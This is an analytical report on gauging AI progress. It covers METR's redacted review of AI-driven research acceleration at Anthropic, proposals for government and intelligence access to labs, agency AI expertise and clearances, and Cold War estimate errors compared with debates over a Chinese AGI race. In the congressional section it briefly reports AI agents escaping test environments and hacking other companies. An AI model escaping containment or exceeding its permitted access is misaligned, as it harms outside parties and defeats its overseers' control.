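The METR assessment that influenced the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is the best example of what an outsider can learn from inside a company. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on staffing, training compute, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the material even included forecasts of a future model's results. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

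The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main results, and other accounts agree with most of them.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
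|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of method, which matters about as much. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

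Most of METR's team estimated that the pace of progress had doubled. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes the report as saying that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in a year as in the two years before. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but only for the current pace, because it thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

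These findings apply to well-specified tasks, which a program can grade. Progress on vaguer work, such as choosing what to research next, may be slower. Anthropic's earlier progress might also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive.

Readers cannot check the conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any nonpublic information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included METR's estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving and details of possible bottlenecks. The company said publication could help other AI developers go faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

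METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticized redactions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. A government inspector with legal powers could have insisted on the check.

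### What inside access revealed

METR could compare the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement was arguably true, but a reader would have thought the threshold was further off. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

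METR also learned when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees. An outsider who relies on release dates will think a company is further behind than it is, and will miss models that it never releases. According to Mowshowitz, the unreleased models make it hard to believe that Anthropic's pace never changed apart from one jump with its Mythos model, although the released models alone are consistent with that.

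Still, Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result, since Anthropic had already published acceleration estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 in documents accompanying its models. For anyone who had read those closely, METR's work mainly provided independent confirmation, which is useful because a company preparing to sell shares might want to exaggerate its progress.

Without the redacted evidence, even experts have to rely on assumptions. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full report, so her position is similar to an outside analyst's. She asked how much AI must be helping researchers if overall progress has become twice as fast. Progress comes from training compute and better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, to double the overall pace.

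Finding better methods takes both researchers' labor and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor, and tripling the pace would take nine times the labor. After allowing for uncertainty and for easy discoveries running out, she estimates roughly ten times. But if labor counted for two-thirds of the result, tripling the pace would take about five times the labor, and if it counted for one-third, 27 times. Anthropic's internal records might show which assumption is closest.

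### Who gets to see the evidence?

Legislatures have also had trouble getting information. On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in Britain and Ireland, refused on December 4, saying the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the risk of publishing the report was no reason to withhold a confidential copy, and asked for one by December 11.

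Byrne is right that these are different questions. Governments routinely handle trade secrets in confidence, for example when they approve medicines. A confidential copy could leak, but so could a copy inside the company.

Members of Congress have mostly asked AI companies for information by letter. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that 51 of them wrote to the two companies in August after AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other companies. Congressional committees, unlike the CIA, can also issue subpoenas, and Mowshowitz endorses a proposal to subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would be slow and might cause a political fight, but it would not require spying.

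### Should intelligence agencies have access?

Without access to American AI companies, intelligence agencies could miss a major advance at home. Suppose a company automated most of its research in March and released nothing until September. An agency that watched only foreign developers would report no change for six months, while the company made at least a year's worth of progress. If Chinese hackers had broken into the company's network, the Chinese government might learn of the breakthrough before the White House did. To judge how far behind a rival is, analysts also need to know what American laboratories can do, since a comparison with released models could be badly out of date.

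Opponents have good reasons to keep the agencies out. Access that begins with test results could expand to customers' conversations, as the monitoring of foreign influence expanded in the 1960s. Officials might leak a training method or take it to a job with a competitor. Foreign customers could stop buying from a company they thought worked for American intelligence, and employees might stop writing down their doubts. Foreign governments would have another reason to treat the laboratories as military targets.

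Both sides have a point, but they are partly arguing about different things. The government has good reason to know when a company automates its research, but little reason to find out secretly, because it can pass a law requiring American companies to report it. It cannot require the same of Chinese developers. Secret collection at home would bring back most of the risks of the 1960s and produce little information that an openly enforced reporting law could not.

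A civilian body, rather than the intelligence agencies, could receive the reports, as NASA does in aviation. In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots to report safety problems, but many distrusted an agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. It removes the names and passes on the lessons.

An AI version could require each leading company to report when its staff began using a new model, how the model did on agreed tests, and how much research AI was doing without human direction. The civilian body would check these reports and give the DNI its conclusions, but not the training methods or any customer data. Intelligence analysts would combine those conclusions with what they knew about foreign developers. CAISI is an obvious candidate for the civilian body because it already tests American and Chinese models, although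 other agencies could do the job.

The comparison with aviation has limits. NASA can hide who made a report because there are many thousands of pilots. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an analyst could easily guess which one had doubled its pace. Pilots report partly because doing so can spare them a penalty, whereas the law would have to require AI companies to report. The civilian body would also need the power to inspect their records when a report looked incomplete.

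Such a body would also attract foreign spies, since it would hold the secrets of every leading laboratory. It could reduce this danger by having inspectors read the most sensitive records at each company and bring back only their conclusions.

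## Do the agencies have people who can judge frontier AI?

The US intelligence agencies probably have too few people who can judge frontier AI, but outsiders cannot be sure because the agencies do not publish how many such people they employ. The public evidence is indirect and comes from officials' statements, staff cuts, and figures on pay and security clearances.

### The skills a team would need

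Judging a rival's AI takes at least five kinds of knowledge, and few people have more than two of them.

| Skill | A question it helps answer | Where most of the experts work |
|---|---|---|
| Training large models | Could this new method really halve the computing needed? | AI companies |
| Evaluating models | Does this score show ability, or did the questions leak? | AI companies, METR, CAISI and UK AISI |
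| Chip supply chains | How many usable chips could Huawei make next year? | Chip companies and research groups |
| Chinese language and institutions | Is this announcement a plan or a boast? | Universities, think tanks and intelligence agencies |
| Intelligence analysis | Could this source be lying? | Intelligence agencies |

Suppose a source reports that a Chinese laboratory matched the best American model after training for 30 days on 10,000 chips. At the chip speed and utilization assumed in the earlier example, that is about 10²⁵ operations, roughly a twelfth of what the trillion-parameter model requires. The source might be wrong, or the laboratory might have copied a stronger model or found a much better method. Any analyst can do the arithmetic, but probably only someone who has trained large models could judge from a description of the method whether it could save that much computation.

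Technical experts need to work with people who know how to use secret sources and read foreign languages. The scientists who misjudged the Soviet calcium shipments understood uranium but were not used to relying on secret sources. CSET's watchboard team could read Chinese, but an AI researcher would have rejected some of its search terms.

### Using AI and judging a rival's AI

Most of what the agencies say publicly about AI concerns their own use of it. CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). In January, IARPA (2026), the intelligence agencies' research arm, introduced five AI research efforts meant to give the agencies new tools. CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026) is mostly about buying technology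 faster and getting officers to use it. Director John Ratcliffe compared the abilities of frontier models to "digital nuclear weapons", but did not discuss who at the CIA assesses foreign models.

Using AI every day will give analysts a feel for its strengths and mistakes, but it will not teach them how many chips a rival needs to train a better model or whether the rival has publicly reported its test scores honestly.

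In July 2024, John Beieler, then the chief AI officer at ODNI, told The Washington Times (2024) that no one was close to AGI and that it was difficult even to measure whether anyone could build it. He said the agencies had no "really good, consistent way" to compare models, because one might be good at coding and poor at answering questions while another was the reverse. CAISI's ability scale has since partly solved this problem for models that CAISI can test, but it does not help with models that developers keep private.

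A year later, Ellis told The Washington Times (2025) that it was "still unclear" when AGI might arrive. He said the CIA was looking broadly at different approaches to AGI through its science directorate, its research laboratories and In-Q-Tel, a venture capital firm that invests on behalf of the agencies, but he would not give details. He conceded that the agencies had historically not monitored technological and economic targets well enough.

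The CIA has since tried to correct this. Ellis said in the April speech that it had doubled its intelligence reporting on foreign technology, which includes chips and cloud computing as well as AI. That shows the subject is getting more attention, but the number of reports is a poor measure of their quality. MeriTalk reported that in September 2026 he still wanted more scientific and technical expertise. He also said the CIA was meeting all its hiring goals and taking on its largest class of operations officers in 20 years. Those officers mainly recruit and run spies, so they could help find a source inside a Chinese laboratory, but somebody else would have to judge what the source reported.

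### Staff cuts

The agencies have been looking for technical staff while shrinking. ODNI had about 2,000 employees in February 2025 and planned to cut this to around 1,300, according to CBS News' *Gabbard cutting Director of National Intelligence staff by roughly 40%*. The office called this a reduction of over 40 percent, but Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025) gives about 35 percent, which fits these figures better. The plan eliminated the Strategic Futures Group, which studied long-term trends, and the External Research Council, according to Particle.news' *Gabbard Unveils 'ODNI 2.0' With 40% Staff Cuts* (2025). Long-term forecasting and contact with outside researchers are useful for AI warning.

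More cuts followed in 2026 under an acting director, Bill Pulte. In the first round, he fired six people and sent 45 back to the agencies that had lent them, according to CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026). A source told CBS that these people had no tasks or outdated ones. DiMolfetta reported in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (2026) that by late July Pulte was on a fifth round and had announced a 30 percent reduction without saying how many people it affected. If he was counting from 1,300, about 900 would remain.

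These cuts probably damaged coordination more than expertise. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Pulte had sent more officers back to their home agencies than he had fired, and an analyst who returns to the CIA still works in intelligence. By November, the new director, Jay Clayton, was asking some of the officers to return, according to Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026).

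Other agencies lost people outright. The NSA's workforce shrank by about 2,000 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). Its exact size is secret, but a Maryland state document from 2024 gives about 39,000, which would put the loss at around 5 percent. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the administration also planned to shrink the CIA by 1,200 people over several years, partly by hiring less.

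These figures don't show how many AI specialists left. Ellis told Axios that month, in *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025), that the coming cuts were "actually an opportunity in some ways" to reshape the workforce. That could be true if managers chose who left, but many departures were voluntary, and people with good outside offers can leave most easily. The tax agency, which can publish more, is an example of what may happen. It lost dozens of employees involved in AI projects in 2025, according to *GAO Warns IRS Lacks AI Talent and Strategy Amid Staff Cuts* (2026), CDO Magazine's account of a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report.

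Even officials who can see the secret figures may not know how many AI specialists their agencies have. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Defense Department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce, FEDweek reported. The department includes several of the largest intelligence agencies.

### Pay and security clearances

The ordinary federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year. AI companies have advertised salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, plus shares that may be worth far more. In June 2025, Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Congress has let the intelligence agencies pay more than the usual scale for some technical jobs, but nothing close to these amounts.

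The agencies could afford to match good private salaries if their pay rules allowed it, because a warning team needs few researchers. METR assessed Anthropic with the equivalent of fewer than three full-time staff. Ten researchers at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year, about 0.01 percent of an intelligence budget of more than $100 billion.

Security clearances are harder to fix. An initial Top Secret clearance for a defense contractor's employee took 243 days from start to finish in September 2026, according to ClearanceJobs. In that time, a rival can catch up with the model that was America's best when the applicant applied. A researcher with other offers may not wait that long. Many leading AI researchers in the United States are also not citizens, which normally makes them ineligible for a clearance.

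Official figures look better, but they leave out the slowest tenth of cases and the time officials take to reach a decision after the investigation. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that the time taken to investigate people for high-risk posts, including those needing Top Secret clearance, fell from 157 days to 60. However, the number of pending investigations rose from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000. The council estimates that about 80 percent of workers can start work after a preliminary decision, but they may have to wait longer to read the most sensitive reports.

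Older figures are even weaker evidence. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86 percent of the timing data its auditors checked was inaccurate, and that much of what the government reported to Congress for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. It also cites a 2023 audit of seven intelligence organizations, which found that several had not recorded their clearance times accurately. So nobody can say with confidence how long an AI expert would wait to join the CIA or NSA.

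The government has known about these problems for years. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired, set a goal of an intelligence community that was "AI-ready by 2025". The commission's *AI and the Future of National Intelligence* shows that this mostly meant using AI at every stage of intelligence work. The commission also called for many more technically skilled analysts and faster Top Secret clearances.

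The CIA's 300 projects suggest real progress on using AI, but there was less progress toward the workforce goals. GAO found that average waits for an initial Top Secret clearance grew from 2022 to 2025, and Ellis was still asking for technical staff a year after the commission's deadline.

### How nuclear intelligence borrowed its experts

Intelligence agencies once had a similar shortage of nuclear weapons experts, and they borrowed people who built bombs. In 1965, the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission signed an agreement that set up a group called Z Division at Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons. Livermore scientists studied radioactive samples from Soviet and Chinese tests, using methods they had developed for American tests (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2002). The results helped analysts tell what kind of weapon each country had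 exploded.

Z Division later teamed weapons scientists with experts on particular countries. The scientists could judge whether a design would work, and the country experts could judge why a government might want it. This pairing is the part of Z Division's approach that agencies could most usefully copy for AI warning.

Livermore could lend its experts easily because they already had clearances and worked for a government laboratory. But they had some stake in the answer, since a larger Soviet threat was an argument for more weapons research. Good advice also doesn't always prevail, as the Energy Department's centrifuge experts found in the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes.

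### Who could lend AI experts?

Frontier AI companies now know far more about training large models than the national laboratories, which are the obvious place for the agencies to look for expertise. Livermore's El Capitan, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, has about 44,000 processors suited to AI. That is less than half the number of chips in the 150-megawatt data center described earlier, and it mainly simulates nuclear weapons. The laboratories would be more useful for testing a stolen foreign model, because they have secure computers and cleared scientists to run it.

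CAISI has more relevant experience, since it has already tested several Chinese models. But its staff work mostly with models they can run, and warning would often require them to judge a private system from a few intercepted test results. CAISI could give a small group clearances for this while the rest of the staff kept working in the open, but it would still have to recruit on government pay.

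Contractors can pay more than the government, but their employees face the same 243-day wait. Some contractors also sell AI to the agencies they would advise. The CIA announced partnerships with AI and microchip companies in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *CIA Looks to Speed Up Access to New Tech* (2026). These companies may know a lot about foreign competitors, but they mainly supply the CIA with tools.

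Short-term secondments from AI companies would bring the most current knowledge. ODNI has run an exchange program with private companies, and in 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives, including some from Meta and OpenAI, as part-time reserve officers. A reserve of AI researchers would suit warning work well. The agencies could give 30 researchers security clearances in advance and call on a few for a week when a surprising model appeared. They would need to replace members regularly, because somebody who left a leading laboratory two years ago may not know its current methods.

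### Conflicts of interest

An OpenAI engineer who assesses DeepSeek has a financial stake in the conclusion. If the engineer reports that China is close behind, officials may tighten chip controls or spend more on American AI, and either could raise the value of OpenAI's shares. The engineer might also learn secrets about other American companies. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work without a waiver on matters that affect their own or their employer's finances. If applied strictly, the law could exclude many of the best-informed people.

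The agencies could reduce the problem by asking borrowed experts narrow questions, such as whether a described training method would work, and leaving the overall judgment to permanent analysts. They could put the same question to experts from two competing companies and state in the assessment which experts held shares in which companies. An expert from a university or a nonprofit could check their answers.

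Relying on companies also exposes the agencies to political disputes. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to phase out its products, according to Defense One. A warning team that had borrowed most of its experts from Anthropic could have lost them at the same time.

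### Could AI do the analysis?

AI could make up for part of the shortage. A model can translate Chinese papers, check the arithmetic in a technical report and sort search results. In the earlier watchboard example, a model that picked out the 100 most relevant results would cut the weekly reading from 100 hours to five, leaving analysts time to check a sample of the rest.

Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report produced with no human involvement, but the Special Competitive Studies Project's *AI+Intelligence Summit* calls it "AI-assisted". Ellis expects AI "coworkers" to help draft judgments and check drafts against the CIA's standards, but not to do the analysts' thinking.

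Someone still has to notice when the model is wrong, which takes the expertise the agencies lack. Speakers at the summit warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's confident answer. The analyst may also be using one company's model to assess a competitor's. A model that finished training before a new method appeared may not recognize that method's importance.

The agencies could find out how far to trust such analysis by having models predict the abilities of the next Chinese releases and scoring the predictions afterward. Testing the models on DeepSeek's R1 would prove little, since their training data probably includes what happened.

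## Have warnings about Chinese AI progress been exaggerated?

Some warnings about Chinese AI progress have been exaggerated. Nobody has published good evidence that the Chinese government is running a crash program to build AGI, although some American officials talk as if it were. Warnings that Chinese companies are only months behind American ones have held up much better, and many people in Washington underestimated those companies before DeepSeek released R1. American intelligence also both overestimated and underestimated Soviet bombers and missiles in the 1950s.

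### The bomber gap

At a Moscow air display in 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten Bison heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations, making it look as if there were at least 20. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of estimates of Soviet strategic forces, analysts could then assume a fleet of up to 40, because some aircraft are always out of service.

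In 1954, the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. In March 1956, they forecast that it would have 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, another heavy bomber, in service by that date. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in its long-range bomber force.

The agencies admitted in the 1956 estimate that they lacked the evidence for a confident forecast. They had reasoned largely from what they thought Soviet leaders must want, and they noted that Moscow might turn to missiles instead, as it did. The "bomber gap" became a political issue despite these caveats. Advocates of air power had been calling for more American bombers since at least 1948, and Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes their campaign intensifying after the air show.

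In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases, and the photos showed no Bison bombers at any of them. The White House used this evidence to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers. But the CIA could not tell Congress where its new, lower estimates of Soviet bombers came from, so the dispute did not end at once.

### The missile gap

In 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That December, US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs as early as mid-1960. The agencies had lowered their forecasts by February 1960, but the new forecasts were still far too high. The table, from the formerly secret CIA history *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), compares the February forecasts with what analysts later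 established.

| Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number | Agencies' forecast | Air Force dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The analysts could not see most of the Soviet Union. As Howard Stoertz explained in a 1968 review, kept in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), they concluded that a lack of firm evidence of launch sites did not mean there were none. That was true, but they should still have given the lack of evidence some weight. Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. By April 1960, a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only one, the known test range.

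Soviet leaders also encouraged the mistake. In February 1959, Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June. The end of the bomber gap added to the error, because when the Soviets built fewer bombers than expected, analysts presumed that the effort had gone into missiles.

By August 1960, the agencies disagreed about how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have in mid-1963. The Air Force expected 700, the CIA's director 400, and the Army and Navy 200. The estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, which Parkinson and Potter say supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet force, since it operated America's bombers and ICBMs. The Army and Navy made the most accurate forecast, but they competed with the Air Force for money, so their accuracy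 does not prove that they were more impartial.

Politicians used the high figures too. Senators including John F. Kennedy supported Air Force generals who challenged the Eisenhower administration's defense policy, and Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

New sources settled the argument. In August 1960, a Corona satellite returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from orbit. The next spring, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. That summer, analysts identified two ICBM complexes in satellite pictures. In September, the agencies lowered their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department later published. They now expected 75 to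 125 by mid-1963, a range that included the actual number. The Air Force dissented again and predicted about 250.

The agencies had overestimated the number of Soviet missiles that could reach America, but they had underestimated how many shorter-range missiles the Soviets wanted. They acknowledged this in the September estimate, which put the number of launchers for shorter-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within range of Europe. The Soviets eventually built the ICBMs too. In another estimate published by the State Department, the agencies expected 205 to 235 ICBM launchers by mid-1964. By then, anyone who had concluded from the missile gap that the Soviet threat was imaginary would have been badly wrong.

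### The claim that China is racing to AGI

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission to advise it on relations with China. The commission's top recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". He was also an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defense contracts.

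The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for evidence in the commission's 793-page report. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he writes that the report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He also found technical errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The commissioners defined AGI inconsistently, as systems at least as good as humans that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

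Lovely argued, correctly, that the commission had failed to show that China was racing, though he did not claim that it wasn't. Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, later defended the recommendation in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), saying that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed". That isn't evidence about China, though it may be a reason for the United States to move quickly.

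Johnson (2025) makes a much more serious case in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organization. He traces official interest in general AI from a 2017 national plan to the "AI+" plan of August 2025. In 2020, the central and Beijing governments backed a new institute dedicated to general AI. Beijing's city government promised in 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI", and in 2025 Shanghai launched a program covering several approaches to AGI, including robots and brain-inspired systems.

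These documents show growing official interest, but Johnson's claims often go beyond them. He calls Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 a "tacit endorsement" of AGI as an attainable goal. Helen Toner of CSET points out in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* that the official summary mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The AI+ plan does not refer to AGI directly either. Johnson infers the goal from the plan's support for AI agents and large general models, which China would also want if it only hoped for more productive factories.

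Local programs are also weak evidence because companies have a good reason to use the label "general AI" when officials pay for it. In 2023, for example, Anhui province held a general AI competition in which winning projects could qualify for multimillion-dollar subsidies.

### One Chinese phrase, two possible meanings

Much of the argument depends on how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It can mean AGI, or merely "general-purpose AI", which might describe any chatbot that can handle many tasks.

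William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET think the distinction matters little. They told Kuo in *Chinese artificial general intelligence* that their team has studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese phrase. But CSET's own translators chose "general purpose AI" for *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence is not Merely About Technological Competition*, an essay by Zhu, a leading Chinese researcher. They said they based the choice on how Chinese writers usually use the term.

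The phrase first appeared in a Politburo meeting summary in April 2023, according to GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*. In *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher who studies Chinese industrial policy, notes that the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily* later explained it as the opposite of AI built for one task. He takes this as support for reading the phrase as "general-purpose AI". But the article he quotes also equates the phrase with "strong AI" and describes a system that can generalize the way people do, which is fairly close to AGI.

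No single translation of the phrase will be right everywhere. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, plainly means AGI when he uses it in a speech about AI that surpasses humans and improves itself, but city officials may not when they use it in a plan for computing subsidies. An analyst should judge each document from its context and mark the unclear ones, because a software search that counted every use as a reference to AGI would greatly exaggerate Beijing's interest in it.

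The latest disputed case is China's five-year plan, published in March 2026. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society says in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that the plan calls on the country to "explore" the development of AGI. In the same forum, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. In an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one contributor argues that the AGI passage will commit state resources because local officials' promotions usually depend on such plans, but another observes that it takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. Analysts should probably treat the passage as a sign of interest and check whether ministries give the goal a budget or a deadline.

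### What companies want and what the state wants

Many leaders of Chinese AI companies openly say they want to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called AGI "our destination", using the English abbreviation. The heads of Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax have said similar things. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* warns Western observers against treating DeepSeek as the only such company.

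Chan sees no similar urgency in government policy. He thinks Chinese officials doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI soon, expect to catch up quickly if America gets there first, and see AI as a tool like electricity or the internet. In *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026), he describes a Chinese focus on efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who has called the AGI race with China a dangerous fiction, reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 Wire China article with Kristy Loke. They wrote that most influential Chinese policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent, and that nobody had seen signs of a Manhattan-type project.

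Chan names three signs that would suggest he is wrong: Beijing letting companies import as many advanced Nvidia chips as possible, taking over their data centers to pool computing power, and stopping them from publishing their best models. None of this had happened when he wrote in February 2026. Since then, the third sign has begun to appear. Officials have discussed restricting foreign access to the best models, and China proposed export controls in October. But China might also restrict its models for commercial reasons.

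Spending is also consistent with Chan's argument. In testimony to a House committee in April, Chan (2026) compared Alibaba's plan to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. He used the phrase "Manhattan Project-like" only for China's effort to make its own chips. That effort could eventually support a push for AGI, but China would want it anyway because of American export controls.

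How much the lack of visible signs of a secret Chinese crash program should reassure analysts depends on how likely such a program would be to leave them. Suppose analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that a program exists. If it would have had an 80 percent chance of leaving signs by now, looking and finding none should lower their estimate to about 8 percent. If it would have had only a 20 percent chance, their estimate should fall only to about 26 percent. The 80 percent figure is probably closer for a project as large as the biggest American ones, which would need enormous data centers, while the 20 percent figure may fit a small research program better.

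Even if the skeptics are right about Beijing, they have not shown that China is unlikely to build AGI. American companies are trying hard to build AGI even though the US government has no AGI project of its own. Chinese companies could do the same without an order from Xi. For a warning analyst, government policy matters mainly because it affects how many chips the companies can get, how much they keep secret and what happens to a successful model.

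Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) concluded in August 2026 that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but was not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. His view fits the public evidence better than Johnson's claim that AGI is a top state priority or the claim that Beijing hardly cares.

### Who gains from each story

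American AI companies have used the race with China to argue for policies they want. OpenAI has argued that "America loses" without measures such as access to copyrighted training data, and Lovely notes that its chief lobbyist spoke of a "compute gap" in 2024. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies making the case in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The argument can help them win subsidies and avoid regulation.

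Intelligence agencies may get more money if they report a growing threat, and officials often face worse consequences for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm. Think tanks have interests too. CSET, for example, wants a national center for tracking foreign technology, which would be more useful if China's ambitions were serious.

The skeptics also have interests in this debate. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke want the United States to cooperate with China on AI risks, which is easier to defend if China is not racing toward AGI. Nvidia would sell more chips if officials thought exports to China were harmless. The Chinese government has reason to appear unthreatening while Chinese companies seek foreign customers. The founders of those companies, however, may exaggerate their progress toward AGI to attract investors and staff.

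These interests are reasons to check a claim rather than reject it. The Army and Navy stood to gain from low missile estimates, but their estimates were the best available.

### The cost of guessing too low

Underestimating China's progress could do as much harm as exaggerating it. If officials overestimate export controls, as they did before R1, they might not fix flaws in hospital or power-grid software before a Chinese model can exploit them. They might also leave American models poorly protected because they think nobody in China could make good use of a stolen one.

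The belief that China prefers to follow rather than lead could be especially misleading. Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at a meeting in Beijing that Chinese teams can quickly reproduce a technical approach once someone has shown it works. If he is right, China could have AGI soon after the United States does, without having raced for it.

Overestimating China's progress has its own dangers, including rushed safety checks and a race that the warnings help to start. If Chinese leaders saw a new Manhattan Project in America, they might well start their own, and American officials would then think their original warning had been right.

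### Can the agencies guard against both errors?

Recorded dissents help, but the missile gap shows their limits. Readers of the August 1960 estimate could see that the agencies disagreed, but not easily who had the better evidence, and they could pick whichever figure suited them. Making the agencies show their evidence was more useful. Other analysts could check the Air Force's suspected launch sites one by one only after they obtained its closely held list. If an agency believes that China has a secret AGI project, it should have to tell the others which buildings, people or messages it has in mind.

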